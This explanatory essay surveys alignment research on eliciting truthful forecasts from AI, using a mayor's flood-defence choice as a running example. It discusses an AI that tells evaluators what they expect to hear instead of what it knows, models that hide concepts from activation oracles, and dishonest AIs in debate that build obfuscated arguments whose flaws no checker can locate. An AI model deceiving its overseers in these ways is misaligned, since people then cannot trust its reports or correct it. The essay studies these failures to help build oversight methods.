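The title refers to the impossibility of a guarantee. Perfect labels for the easy cases are not enough by themselves to assure the mayor that she is hearing the AI's real forecast. The proof does not show how likely the simulator is, and it doesn't cover a strategy that favours honest AIs for some reason besides their answers, as the penalties in the SmartVault game were meant to do.

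Some of the assumptions make the developers' job easier than it would be in practice, namely that the AI and the developers think in terms of the same variables, that every question has one clear meaning, and that the AI is never mistaken about what it observes. Other assumptions limit where the results apply. For example, the result about predictable mistakes holds only if the AI's answer affects nothing except its reward, but a warning about salt might stop the city from building the embankment.

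An AI could also be honest by this definition and still mislead the mayor, because it reports only the most likely value. If the mayor asked whether a great storm will come over the wall, the AI would answer "no" whether it thought the probability was 0.1 or 0.2, even though the better choice switches from the wall to the embankment at 0.175. Friedl and colleagues studied plain assertions because that is how language models usually talk, and they accept that questions about probabilities would need a different definition.

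### Reading the AI's internal state

Developers could also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, instead of judging only its answers. An activation oracle is a language model trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them. It might find the salt forecast there even if the flood AI never mentions salt.

But these oracles, like the reporter, need right answers to learn from, because developers train them on activations paired with written answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests oracles on models that use a secret word internally but avoid saying it, and warns that a fine-tuned oracle can develop blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the confidence an oracle states in writing gives almost no information about whether its answer is correct.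 If an oracle told the mayor it was 95% sure the wells would stay fresh, she should give that figure little weight.

### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels cause the problem, developers could try to do without them. Unsupervised elicitation methods look for a pattern that a model's representation of truth should have. One method relies on the fact that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. Without using labels for which statements are true, it searches the model's activations for a direction along which the two get confident and opposite scores, and treats that direction as the model's representation of truth.

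Properties other than truth can produce the same pattern, though. A conservative might agree with a statement and disagree with its denial, so the search could find political leaning instead of truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how badly such methods fail under three conditions the researchers expect in real use. They also tested easy-to-hard methods, which learn from labelled examples of a much simpler task.

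One condition is that something in the data stands out more than truth does. The researchers gave older Llama models pairs of solutions to school maths problems and added a character who agreed with one solution at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation or changing the tense lowered accuracy much less. Nearly every method sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness in online comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely. In the mayor's case, a method like this might pick up what the city's officials tend to say about the wells.

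Another condition is that nearly all the examples are of one kind. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious, and made 99% or 100% of the training examples safe. They measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. No method that learned from these examples scored above 75%. A probe trained only on comparisons between numbers reached 87% with the larger model but 67% with the smaller one. Lopsided data did less harm in maths, where two of the methods still worked well when trained only on wrong solutions. Flood records may be lopsided too, if most past schemes did not affect the wells.

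In the remaining condition, the model cannot settle some of the questions. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions and hoped the opinions would get middling scores. Instead, the methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that one method ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. If the mayor used a method like these to extract a forecast about salt, it could also return a confident verdict that the wall is better, and she could not tell from the score that the verdict was only an opinion.

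No technique did reliably well under any of the three conditions. Averaging several methods, or combining unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard ones, sometimes helped. The researchers did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, and newer models may do better. But developers who relied on one of these methods for a sixty-year forecast would have no correct answers to check it against, so they might not notice a failure until the wells turned salty.

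### Telling the model who is judging it

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the flawed feedback but describes its flaws to the model, by labelling each training example with a description of the evaluator. When people use the model, they give it a label for a better evaluator than any in its training, and hope it behaves as if that evaluator were judging it. For the flood AI, developers might label most of the training answers "judged by someone who cannot see the aquifer", then ask the mayor's question under the label "judged by someone who can see everything".

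In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on political articles with a known slant, each labelled with its slant. Before this training, an AI grader found 82.0% of the model's responses even-handed. After it, the grader found 64.8% even-handed under the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. The same training without labels reduced the figure to 49.8%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

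The other experiment is closer to the mayor's problem. A model had to decide whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right, and it earned some reward for agreeing with wrong answers. The amount depended on how suggestible the evaluator was. Without labels stating the evaluator's suggestibility, the trained model accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time. With those labels in training, and a final label for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the average fell to 21.6%. That average covers nine training runs, of which six worked well and three failed to remove the model's habit of agreeing.

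The task was also easier than the groundwater case. Whenever the suggestibility score was below 1, the model got more reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it, so training included many cases in which the truthful answer got the most reward. The final label only continued a trend that the model had already seen. No hydrologist can give the flood AI similar practice with consequences that nobody understands, and "someone who can see everything" is very different from any real evaluator. The flood AI might respond by reporting its forecast, or by imagining what the mayor would expect such a person to say.

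### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose building an AI from the start to estimate the probability that a statement is true. This predictor is part of a design called Scientist AI. They call it disinterested because nothing in its training depends on what happens after people use its predictions. It learns from a fixed set of data, and the developers never reward it for pleasing the mayor or for steering the city towards one design.

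The training data also separate facts from claims. Direct measurements and proofs go in as facts, but if a consultant's report states that the wells are safe, the data record only that the consultant wrote this. The system must then consider "the wells are safe" as one possible explanation of why the consultant wrote it, alongside others such as a careless survey. The mayor can therefore ask how likely the eastern wells are to be undrinkable in 2046, rather than what a consultant would say about them. She gets a probability instead of a yes or no, so she could also see whether the chance of a storm coming over the wall is above 0.175.

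Bengio and colleagues target the human simulator by having their system represent what people say and what is true as separate statements. They also reply to the ELK objection that a model's answers need not reflect what it knows. Their system can support a prediction with intermediate statements in ordinary language. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the final answer depends on those probabilities. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises.

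Bengio and colleagues concede that this does not fully resolve ELK, because the network might still hold beliefs that it never expresses as sentences. The approach also assumes that the truth of a claim will usually explain what people write better than the alternatives do, which they say experiments have yet to confirm. This assumption could fail where a whole profession shares a mistake, because the shared belief would then explain what its members write better than the truth does. Bengio and colleagues have specified what the step that sorts text into facts and claims must do, but they have not yet built it. Friedl and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this proposal, say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI.

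Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety guarantee holds even if ELK remains unsolved. To cause the harms they have in mind, a predictor would have to understate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, or by a very large amount. They argue that such predictors are rare and that training has no reason to seek them out, and they prove that

Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

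where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and C is how much training can increase that share. But the guarantee leaves out harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The city could lose the eastern wells because of one such mistake.

### A truthful forecast and two mayors

Suppose researchers solve ELK, and the mayor can be sure that the AI is telling her what it expects to happen, not what she wants to hear. If it told her that the embankment had a 0.8 probability of ruining the eastern wells, she could use that number in her decision. She could also ask the same question about every other plan, including ones too complicated for her engineers to follow.

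Even an honest AI could be wrong, most likely about where people will live in sixty years. The mayor also has to think of the right questions. If she asks only whether the streets will stay dry, a truthful AI can answer yes without mentioning the wells.

She also would not learn from the forecast how good or bad the result is. Christiano and colleagues limit ELK to plain questions about the world, which clearly excludes "How good are the consequences of action A?" Bengio and colleagues likewise do not guarantee that their predictor would arrive at moral truths.

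Two mayors could hear the same truthful forecast and choose differently. One rates the outcome with salty wells at 60, which makes the embankment worth 66, so she builds the wall, which is worth 72. The other cares more about the open shore and less about the wells. She rates that outcome at 75, which makes the embankment worth 78, so she builds the embankment. Neither has made a mistake, and even an AI that knew everything about the aquifer would have to ask which mayor it was working for.

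## Asking narrow questions now and leaving the rest to people later

Each mayor is judging a city sixty years away, and either might change her mind if she lived to see it. In the appendices to their work on ELK, Christiano and colleagues suggest that people judge only what happens to them in the near future and choose whom they trust to judge the rest, so neither mayor would have to judge the distant city. The people they chose would do the same, and the AI would act on the opinion of the last people chosen.

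Christiano and colleagues wanted to show that truthful answers to simple questions might be enough to guide a very capable AI. The proposal assumes that researchers can get such answers, but Friedl and colleagues have since proved that feedback on an AI's behaviour cannot guarantee truthful reporting.

### Questions with plain answers

Narrow elicitation means getting true answers only to questions that people already understand and that have unambiguous answers. This includes "Will the eastern wells be too salty to drink in 2046?" but not "How good are the consequences of action A?" Christiano and colleagues add that people may lack the concepts to judge some distant futures. Deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally, for example, might require ideas that nobody has had yet.

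"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that narrow answers might be enough, because a good future is a bit like the diamond in its vault example. If AI keeps people safe and gives them room to become wiser, they can work out later what they want. Checking that people are safe should also be easy while things are going well. If it becomes hard to say whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI doesn't need to get the borderline cases right.

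People most need to know why everything looks normal. The residents of the eastern district might look healthy on camera because they are healthy, or because someone has replaced them with actors. The AI must not give the ordinary explanation when it is false.

In one of the paper's test cases, people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real makes people fall ill together and "miasma" is the only word these people have for it. If a bioterrorist had instead poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should say there was no miasma. But they would not count a wrong answer here as a failure of ELK, because the idea of miasma is too vague to give clear answers.

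Suppose, for example, that the mayor believes salt gets into a well only when a storm floods it, and she asks the AI how many floods will reach the eastern wells. The AI truthfully answers "none", but salt gets into the wells from below. She would do better to ask whether people will be able to drink the water, because that question doesn't depend on her theory.

In another case, tiny machines in Bob's brain influence his answers. Alice asks him for a random number, and the machines nudge a neuron so that he says 7. The AI may still attribute the 7 to chance, since nobody expects any other explanation. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine makes Bob say "Paris", the AI must not say that he learned it at school, because people have a definite idea of how Bob knows such things, and in this case that idea is wrong.

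Narrow elicitation should therefore expose machines that replace a process people understand. But it can miss machines that act only through what people regard as noise, and those could still change what Bob wants over many years.

### From Monday's mayor to a delegate in 2086

Christiano and colleagues use these narrow answers for indirect normativity, which means giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is good instead of a description of what is good. In its simplest form, their procedure works like this:

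1. A person looks at the people she might be in 24 hours, across all the plans the AI is considering. She asks narrow questions about what happened to each of them and picks the one she would most trust to decide.
2. The AI predicts whom that person would pick as the next delegate, after asking questions of her own.
3. The AI repeats this many times, and the delegates gradually become wiser.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

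Suppose the mayor starts on a Monday and there are two possible Tuesdays. On one, she spends the day with a hydrologist. On the other, she spends it with a contractor who wants to build the wall and tells her that the salt is a myth. On Monday, she asks the AI whether anyone lies to her on either Tuesday, and whether she eats and sleeps. She picks the version of herself who met the hydrologist, and she doesn't need to know anything about salt to do this.

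The Tuesday mayor understands how salt moves, so she can ask better questions. She might prefer to leave the decision to a Wednesday mayor who has visited a town that lost its wells and seen how people there manage with piped water. The Wednesday mayor realises that she has never asked her own farmers what they think, so she picks a Thursday mayor who has. Delegates are still handing over to successors years later, and the one in 2086 may be someone who grew up in the city and knows how things turned out.

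The mayor makes only the first choice herself. The AI predicts everything after that, so she still gets a recommendation on Monday. Instead of a version of herself, she could pick someone else, such as the hydrologist, if she thought that person would decide more wisely. In a fuller version of the procedure, every delegate also has a say in what happens along the way, so the last one doesn't decide everything.

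The clarifying question has changed from "Wall or embankment?" to "Which of these people would you trust to decide?", which the mayor is much better able to answer.

### What the proposal needs

The argument depends on four premises:

- An AI can keep people safe and fairly happy at little cost to its other plans.
- People can accept a future in which AI mostly looks after their basic needs and waits for them to work out what else they want.
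- Small errors in choosing delegates don't add up to a disaster.
- The AI can predict the delegates well enough to act for them.

The first premise matters because the AI may have competitors. If feeding and protecting people took a lot of resources, an AI that did so could lose out to one that didn't.

The third is hard to assess. Sixty years of daily choices makes about 21,900 links. If each link had a one-in-a-million chance of sending the chain somewhere bad, and no later delegate could repair the damage, the chance of a bad result would be

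1 − (1 − 0.000001)^21,900 ≈ 2%.

If each link had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake, a bad result would be almost certain. Real delegates might notice and correct some mistakes. Christiano and colleagues accept the risk because people already live this way. Everyone makes choices that affect who they will be tomorrow and hopes that person will choose well in turn.

That is a good reply for ordinary mistakes. But an AI might search through thousands of possible tomorrows for the one it rates highest, which no person does. The Tuesday mayor who looks most trustworthy could have a fault that Monday's mayor can't see, just as the flood plan with the highest simulated score is probably overrated. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger in a footnote and suggest that people might sometimes delegate to a range of possible people instead of a single favourite.

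For the fourth premise, they think an AI only needs to know that future people won't want to be powerless, and doesn't need to predict the opinions of distant people in any detail. It would keep people safe, gather money and other resources that are useful for almost any purpose, and hand these over once people know what they want. An AI seeking power for itself would have to plan in much the same way, because it would gather resources for its own future copies. An equally capable helpful AI should therefore be able to do the same.

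This would help the AI with some of the city's decisions. It can be fairly sure that the delegate in 2086 won't want a bankrupt city. But it isn't expected to know details like whether that delegate would prefer a suburb or a marsh.

### An advertisement that changes what a viewer wants

Christiano and colleagues themselves raise a harder problem, in which a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends all their time making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to the viewer, so each delegate approves the next, and the last one wants paperclips. An AI that follows the last delegate would help make paperclips and would have no reason to warn anyone about the advertisement.

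They call this subtle manipulation and concede that narrow elicitation probably can't detect it. They try instead to make it ineffective, relying on the fact that it rarely happens unless somebody chooses their actions very carefully. The viewer could have seen any of a huge number of advertisements, and beforehand had no strong preference among them. Nearly all versions of the viewer who saw a different advertisement think a world full of paperclips would be bad. So the AI should go by the average opinion across the futures that looked equally good at the start. If 999 versions rate the paperclip world at 5 out of 100 and one rates it at 100, the average is about 5, so the marketer gains almost nothing.

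The same method could protect the mayor from a contractor who chooses the cover photograph for a report on the sea wall. She doesn't care which photograph she sees, so the AI could take a thousand photographs and consider how she would judge the wall after seeing each one.

It might also be easier for the AI to make future people contented than to do what they wanted. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would have people in one possible future judge a different one, using what today's AI tells them about it. The AI then gains nothing by making the residents of a future easy to please. This partly addresses the problem that the residents of 2086 love their suburb because they grew up in it, since they would no longer be judging their own city. However, the people judging it might come from the future with the marsh and have grown up loving that. Christiano and colleagues list such differences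 in preference among the serious complications they have yet to work out.

Comparing many futures also requires the AI to work out what would have happened if things had gone differently. This is fairly easy when the AI is choosing among its own actions, but harder when it has to imagine every advertisement that a marketer might have picked. Christiano and colleagues think this could remain an open problem even if researchers solve narrow elicitation. An AI less sophisticated than the marketer might know that the marketer exists but not which advertisements the marketer could have picked. Christiano and colleagues hope that rough reasoning would be enough in such a case.

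The method can fail even if no one manipulates people. Suppose people think clearly only in the air they evolved to breathe, and most other mixtures of gases would slowly drive them mad. If the AI averaged over all the atmospheres it could imagine, it would conclude that the mad people were right. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI give more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. They would not let it trust whatever would happen by default, because that may include manipulation, for example by a clever marketer.

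A good argument can be as rare as a manipulative advertisement. Perhaps only one possible mayor in a thousand hears a remark from a farmer that helps her understand what the wells mean to the eastern district. Monday's mayor would pick the Tuesday that includes this conversation if she could tell it would be worth having. Otherwise, averaging would discard the insight along with the advertisements.

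### What people would want if they knew more

An older proposal skips the chain and relies directly on what the person would choose if better informed. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. The mayor is like Fred when she asks for the embankment but wants drinkable wells.

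Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to humanity as a whole. An AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting point, which could be replaced with something better if people's extrapolated wishes supported it.

Yudkowsky distinguishes three things that can make an extrapolation unreliable. "Spread" means a person's future wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" means they contradict each other. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today. The distance is short for the mayor's wish to avoid salty wells, because she would agree as soon as someone told her about the salt. It is long if a wiser mayor would want the whole city to move inland for reasons today's mayor cannot understand.

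A distant wish should count for more as a warning than as an instruction. Yudkowsky's example is a far-future humanity that values cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today can grasp. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where humanity's future decisions are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open, and if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic it should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. (In the same paper, Yudkowsky has second thoughts about building the rules on how much agreement an action needs into the starting design.)

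With CEV, the designers have to specify how to extrapolate people, at least at the start. In the chain of delegates, people choose how they will change, one day at a time. That makes the first steps easier for the mayor to check, though the AI still has to predict where they lead. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends CEV only to designers who are extremely confident they can align an AI on complicated targets.

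Recent critics object to the goal itself. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) questions whether an idealised state reflects human values more truly than the preferences people express now. *Position* (2026) points out that CEV requires someone to solve the whole extrapolation problem, and proposes starting instead from standards people can check today, such as accuracy. Accuracy would help the mayor with the wells, but it wouldn't help her choose between two accurate descriptions.

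### Advice from a perfectly informed self

Philosophers have debated a similar idea for much longer. According to full-information accounts, a person's good is what they would want if they fully understood their options. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of these accounts to the intuitions that a person's good must be connected to what moves them and that informed motives are better than uninformed ones.

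A simple version of the account fails because a fully informed person has different needs from the actual person. Someone going to the cinema benefits from looking up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of that person would already know and would not want to look it up. Many philosophers therefore ask what the informed self would advise the actual person to do, as crazy88 and a co-author explain in a post comparing these accounts with CEV.

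Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised two objections. The first is that a person may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin's (1995) review of the paper gives the example of someone who hurts friends by bluntly pointing out their faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand the hurt, but a person without empathy may be unmoved by an empathetic adviser's wishes. The second is that no such adviser could exist. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy takes a different sort of character from appreciating a life of resolute insensitivity, and anyone who could do both would have no stable personality from which to prefer either.

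Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that the account could require all the information a person can take in instead of all there is. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's related argument that these accounts cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu counts people's ideals for themselves among the things that motivate them.

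Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. One example is a first kiss. Nobody can compare all their possible first kisses from experience, because after one or two they can no longer have a first kiss. As crazy88 and the co-author set them out, Sobel's main objections are these:

- A person's informed self changes over time, and the different versions may give conflicting advice.
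- The adviser could live each possible life, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. But remembering a life may give a poor sense of what it was like to live it.
- Going through all this might drive the adviser mad.
- An adviser used to a nearly perfect existence might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying point, that the limitations these accounts remove help to shape how people value things in the first place.

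Despite all this, Sobel (2009) considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible available. *Subjectivism and Idealization* defends them against the charge that subjectivists, who ground a person's good in that person's desires, have no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't really for the thing as it is. For example, the mayor who wants an embankment with fresh wells behind it probably can't have what she wants.

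In reply, crazy88 and the co-author propose simulating many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, and letting them vote and bargain. They think this avoids all of Sobel's objections except the last, because no version has to live every life. They also note that CEV has an easier task than the philosophical accounts, because it only has to help an AI find out roughly what is good for people, not define it. But if the versions are chosen carelessly, many of them might have been driven mad by their simulated lives.

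The chain of delegates also avoids some of these problems. Nobody in it has to experience every life, and each delegate differs only slightly from the one before. Rosati's first objection still applies, because each delegate can trust the next without the first having reason to trust the last. Monday's mayor may trust Tuesday's, who trusts Wednesday's, and so on up to a delegate in 2086 whose opinions would appal Monday's mayor.

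### Decisions that cannot wait

The proposal works best when people can put off the hard questions, but the next great storm may arrive before the city's residents have decided what they want. The mayor could put up temporary barriers while they decide. Whether that is wise depends on how much they are likely to learn in that time and how risky it is to wait.

Suppose the city is equally likely to end up with the values of either mayor from the earlier example. The wall is worth 72 with either set of values, and the embankment is worth 66 with one and 78 with the other. If the city chooses now, either design is worth 72 on average. If it waits until it knows its values, it can choose the better design each time, which is worth 75 on average. But if a ruinous flood, worth 0, has probability q during the wait, waiting is worth only

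75 × (1 − q),

which is more than 72 only if q is below 4%. If the temporary barriers leave a 1% chance of such a flood each year, the city can afford to wait about four years, even if the barriers themselves cost nothing. That might be long enough to try out a marsh on one field, but nobody will have lived with either design for sixty years.

The AI can look for plans that are easier to undo, such as banning new houses on the low ground for now or building the wall in stages. The mayor can check such a plan with narrow questions, such as whether the city could still switch to the embankment in ten years and what the switch would cost. If no such plan exists and the barriers won't hold, she has to choose this year, using only the parts of the AI's forecast she can understand.

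## Breaking a hard question into parts a person can judge

The mayor might understand more of the AI's forecast if she could consider it one part at a time. Decomposition means breaking a question into smaller ones. This helps her only if someone in the city can answer the smaller questions and those answers together settle the large one. A forecast about an aquifer may have thousands of parts, so she also needs a way to trust the whole without reading all of it.

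Her question might break down like this:

Wall or embankment?

- If the city builds the embankment, will people be able to drink from the eastern wells in twenty years?
  - How far will the sea have risen by then? *(no resident could judge this)*
  - How easily does salt water move through the ground between the shore and the wells? *(no resident could judge this)*
  - How much water does the eastern district pump?
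- If the city builds the wall, how many people will live behind it in sixty years?
  - How many houses does the plan for the low ground allow?
  - Will people still buy houses there after the next great storm? *(no resident could judge this)*
- How much would each result matter?
  - Would the eastern district accept piped water instead of its wells?
  - Is a drier old town worth the loss of the farmland?

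Residents can answer four of the seven questions at the ends of the branches. Splitting some of the others further would help. A resident can't say how easily salt moves through the ground, but can look at a core of earth from a borehole and see whether a layer is clay, which mostly blocks water, or sand, which lets it through. The AI might need to ask hundreds of questions like that to cover the half kilometre between the shore and the wells, and somebody would still have to know how to combine the answers. Splitting helps much less with the question about house buyers, because its parts (when the storm comes, what insurers do next) are as hard to predict as the whole.

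The last two questions are for residents to decide. They may disagree, though, and then no calculation turns their answers into a single verdict.

### Combining the AI's answers

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining an AI's answers to its subquestions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the training, which goes roughly like this:

1. A person takes a question they cannot answer and splits it into subquestions.
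2. The AI answers each subquestion.
3. The person works out the answer to the original question from the AI's answers.
4. Developers train the AI to give that answer directly.
5. The person moves on to harder questions, with a better AI to answer the subquestions.

Because human time is expensive, developers also train models to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) reports a test on tasks with known answers. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples to learn to split the tasks.

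The method is for tasks that an expert can split into parts but not solve, and the mayor may not be able to split hers. If she doesn't know that salt can reach a well from below, she will never ask how easily it moves through the ground, and the AI will learn to answer without considering it. Mistakes can also build up. Suppose every answer depends on ten smaller ones, all of which must be right, and the AI gets 99% of the smallest ones right. If its errors are independent, about 90% of the answers one level up will be right, and about 37% of the answers two levels up.

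### Two AIs and one path through the tree

In debate, the mayor wouldn't have to think of the salt herself, because an AI trying to win would bring it up. Irving and colleagues set up debate as a zero-sum game between two AIs. Each AI sees the question and states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. The first AI suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge prefers it until the first AI points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never compare the beaches or the flight times. If the first AI gives up on Alaska and suggests Hawaii instead, it loses, because the second AI only had to show that Bali was better than Alaska.

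The full case for the right answer is a tree of every argument, objection and reply. A debate follows one path through that tree, and the AI looking for a mistake chooses the path. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about alignment research, Beth Barnes explains why one path can be enough. If that AI picks the path most likely to contain a mistake and the judge finds none, the judge can be confident about the rest of the tree. Similarly, a beginner can judge two Go players by watching one game and counting the score at the end.

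This can greatly reduce the checking required. Suppose the AI simulates the city's groundwater one day at a time for sixty years, about 21,900 steps, and a second AI says the result is wrong. The first AI states what the groundwater looked like after thirty years. The second says whether the mistake came before or after that point, and they repeat this with the disputed half. After at most fifteen halvings they disagree about a single day, which a clerk with the right formula can check.

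Debate also works better than amplification for long lists of options. An opponent can show that a flood plan isn't the best of a thousand just by naming a better one. A person using amplification to compare the plans in pairs would need about ten levels of subquestions.

### What the complexity result assumes

Irving and colleagues compare debate to a hierarchy in the theory of computation. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If H has to answer questions alone, it can handle the class of problems called P. If an AI proposes an answer and H only checks it, the class becomes NP. In a debate, the AI defending the answer should win when

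∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, there is an opening statement x₀ such that every reply x₁ from the opponent has a good answer x₂, and so on, until H accepts the claim. With a polynomial number of turns, this covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a Go game of limited length. So a weak judge could in principle supervise AIs far more capable than itself.

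The theorem requires both AIs to play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. It also requires a judge that applies a fixed procedure without error and a question with a definite answer. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say debate has to be tested to see whether it works with people.

"AI safety via debate" reports one small experiment, with a program as the judge. Two AIs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One named the correct digit and the other named a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge saw only those. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of digits. With six pixels chosen in debate, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false answer in advance. The AIs couldn't lie about a pixel, so the judge saw only true evidence.

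A human judge also brings false beliefs to the debate. If the mayor still thinks that only floods bring salt into wells, an AI can build its argument on that belief, and its opponent has only a few short statements in which to change her mind. A debate may also depend on premises that both AIs accept and she doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly and avoiding those. They also want judges to reward an AI that admits ignorance and can defend the admission. That would suit the question about house buyers, where an honest AI should argue that nobody can predict the answer and its opponent should have to show otherwise.

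Chance causes a separate problem, because the halving method works only if each step of a simulation has one correct result, and a winter's weather can turn out more than one way. If half of all winters are dry, a dishonest AI could assume sixty dry winters in a row. Nobody could object to any one of them, but the probability of all sixty is about one in 10¹⁸. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with this by having the two AIs generate the random numbers together, so neither can choose the outcomes. The honest AI needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But it has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, although the judge reads few of them.

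### When a machine can check every step

Decomposition is best suited to mathematical proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks.

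A person reading one line a second would need almost 200 days of nonstop reading to finish the proof. Nobody has to read it, because a computer can check every step, and the rules of logic guarantee that the steps add up to the conclusion. Since the computer checks them all, no opponent is needed to point out where to look. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted, but its statement is short.

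Lean could check the arithmetic in the AI's groundwater model, but not whether there is sand where the model assumes clay, whether people will buy houses behind the wall, or whether a marsh is worth more than a suburb. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AIs in future debates could prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate the rest. The mayor would then need debate for nearly everything she is unsure about.

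### A flaw that neither side can find

Following one path works only if the opponent knows which path leads to the mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that the opponent often doesn't know. They had people debate physics questions, such as what happens to an iceberg or to a ball on a string, in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters used many familiar tricks, such as using a vague phrase and deciding later what it had meant, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Under the new rules for AIs, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which didn't know what had been said since.

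One problem, the obfuscated argument, remained after all the changes. This is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but only a few of the many steps are wrong, and the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could make an argument like this for every physics question they had been studying.

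They illustrate the structure with RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing where the factors are. If the debate kept splitting the range, the honest debater would have to find a factor.

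The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest argument, saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. In this example, the honest debater might still win by explaining why testing a number is so much easier than factoring it. Barnes and Christiano don't expect RSA-2048 itself to cause trouble. They found honest and dishonest physics arguments much harder to tell apart, because the honest ones were also long and depended on many steps. Two honest arguments already had about thirty steps each when less than half of the tree was complete. To reach the right verdict, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step. If sixty steps must all be right and a judge is 99% sure of each one independently, the judge should be only 55% sure of the conclusion.

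Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in 1,000 is flawed, checking ten finds it 1% of the time, and a 50% chance of finding it takes 500 checks. Suppose an AI gives the mayor a thousand-step argument that the eastern wells will stay fresh. Its opponent has learned from hundreds of other aquifers that the wells won't stay fresh, but can't point to the flawed step. The mayor checks ten steps and finds nothing wrong, just as she would if the argument were sound.

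Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument in two cases: when it is small enough that random checking would find a flaw, or when it is so robust that only many flaws could overturn it. In complexity theory terms, realistic debaters reduce the class of trustworthy answers from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems where a checker with some randomness can verify a written proof in polynomial time. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind, and that amplification has the same limitation.

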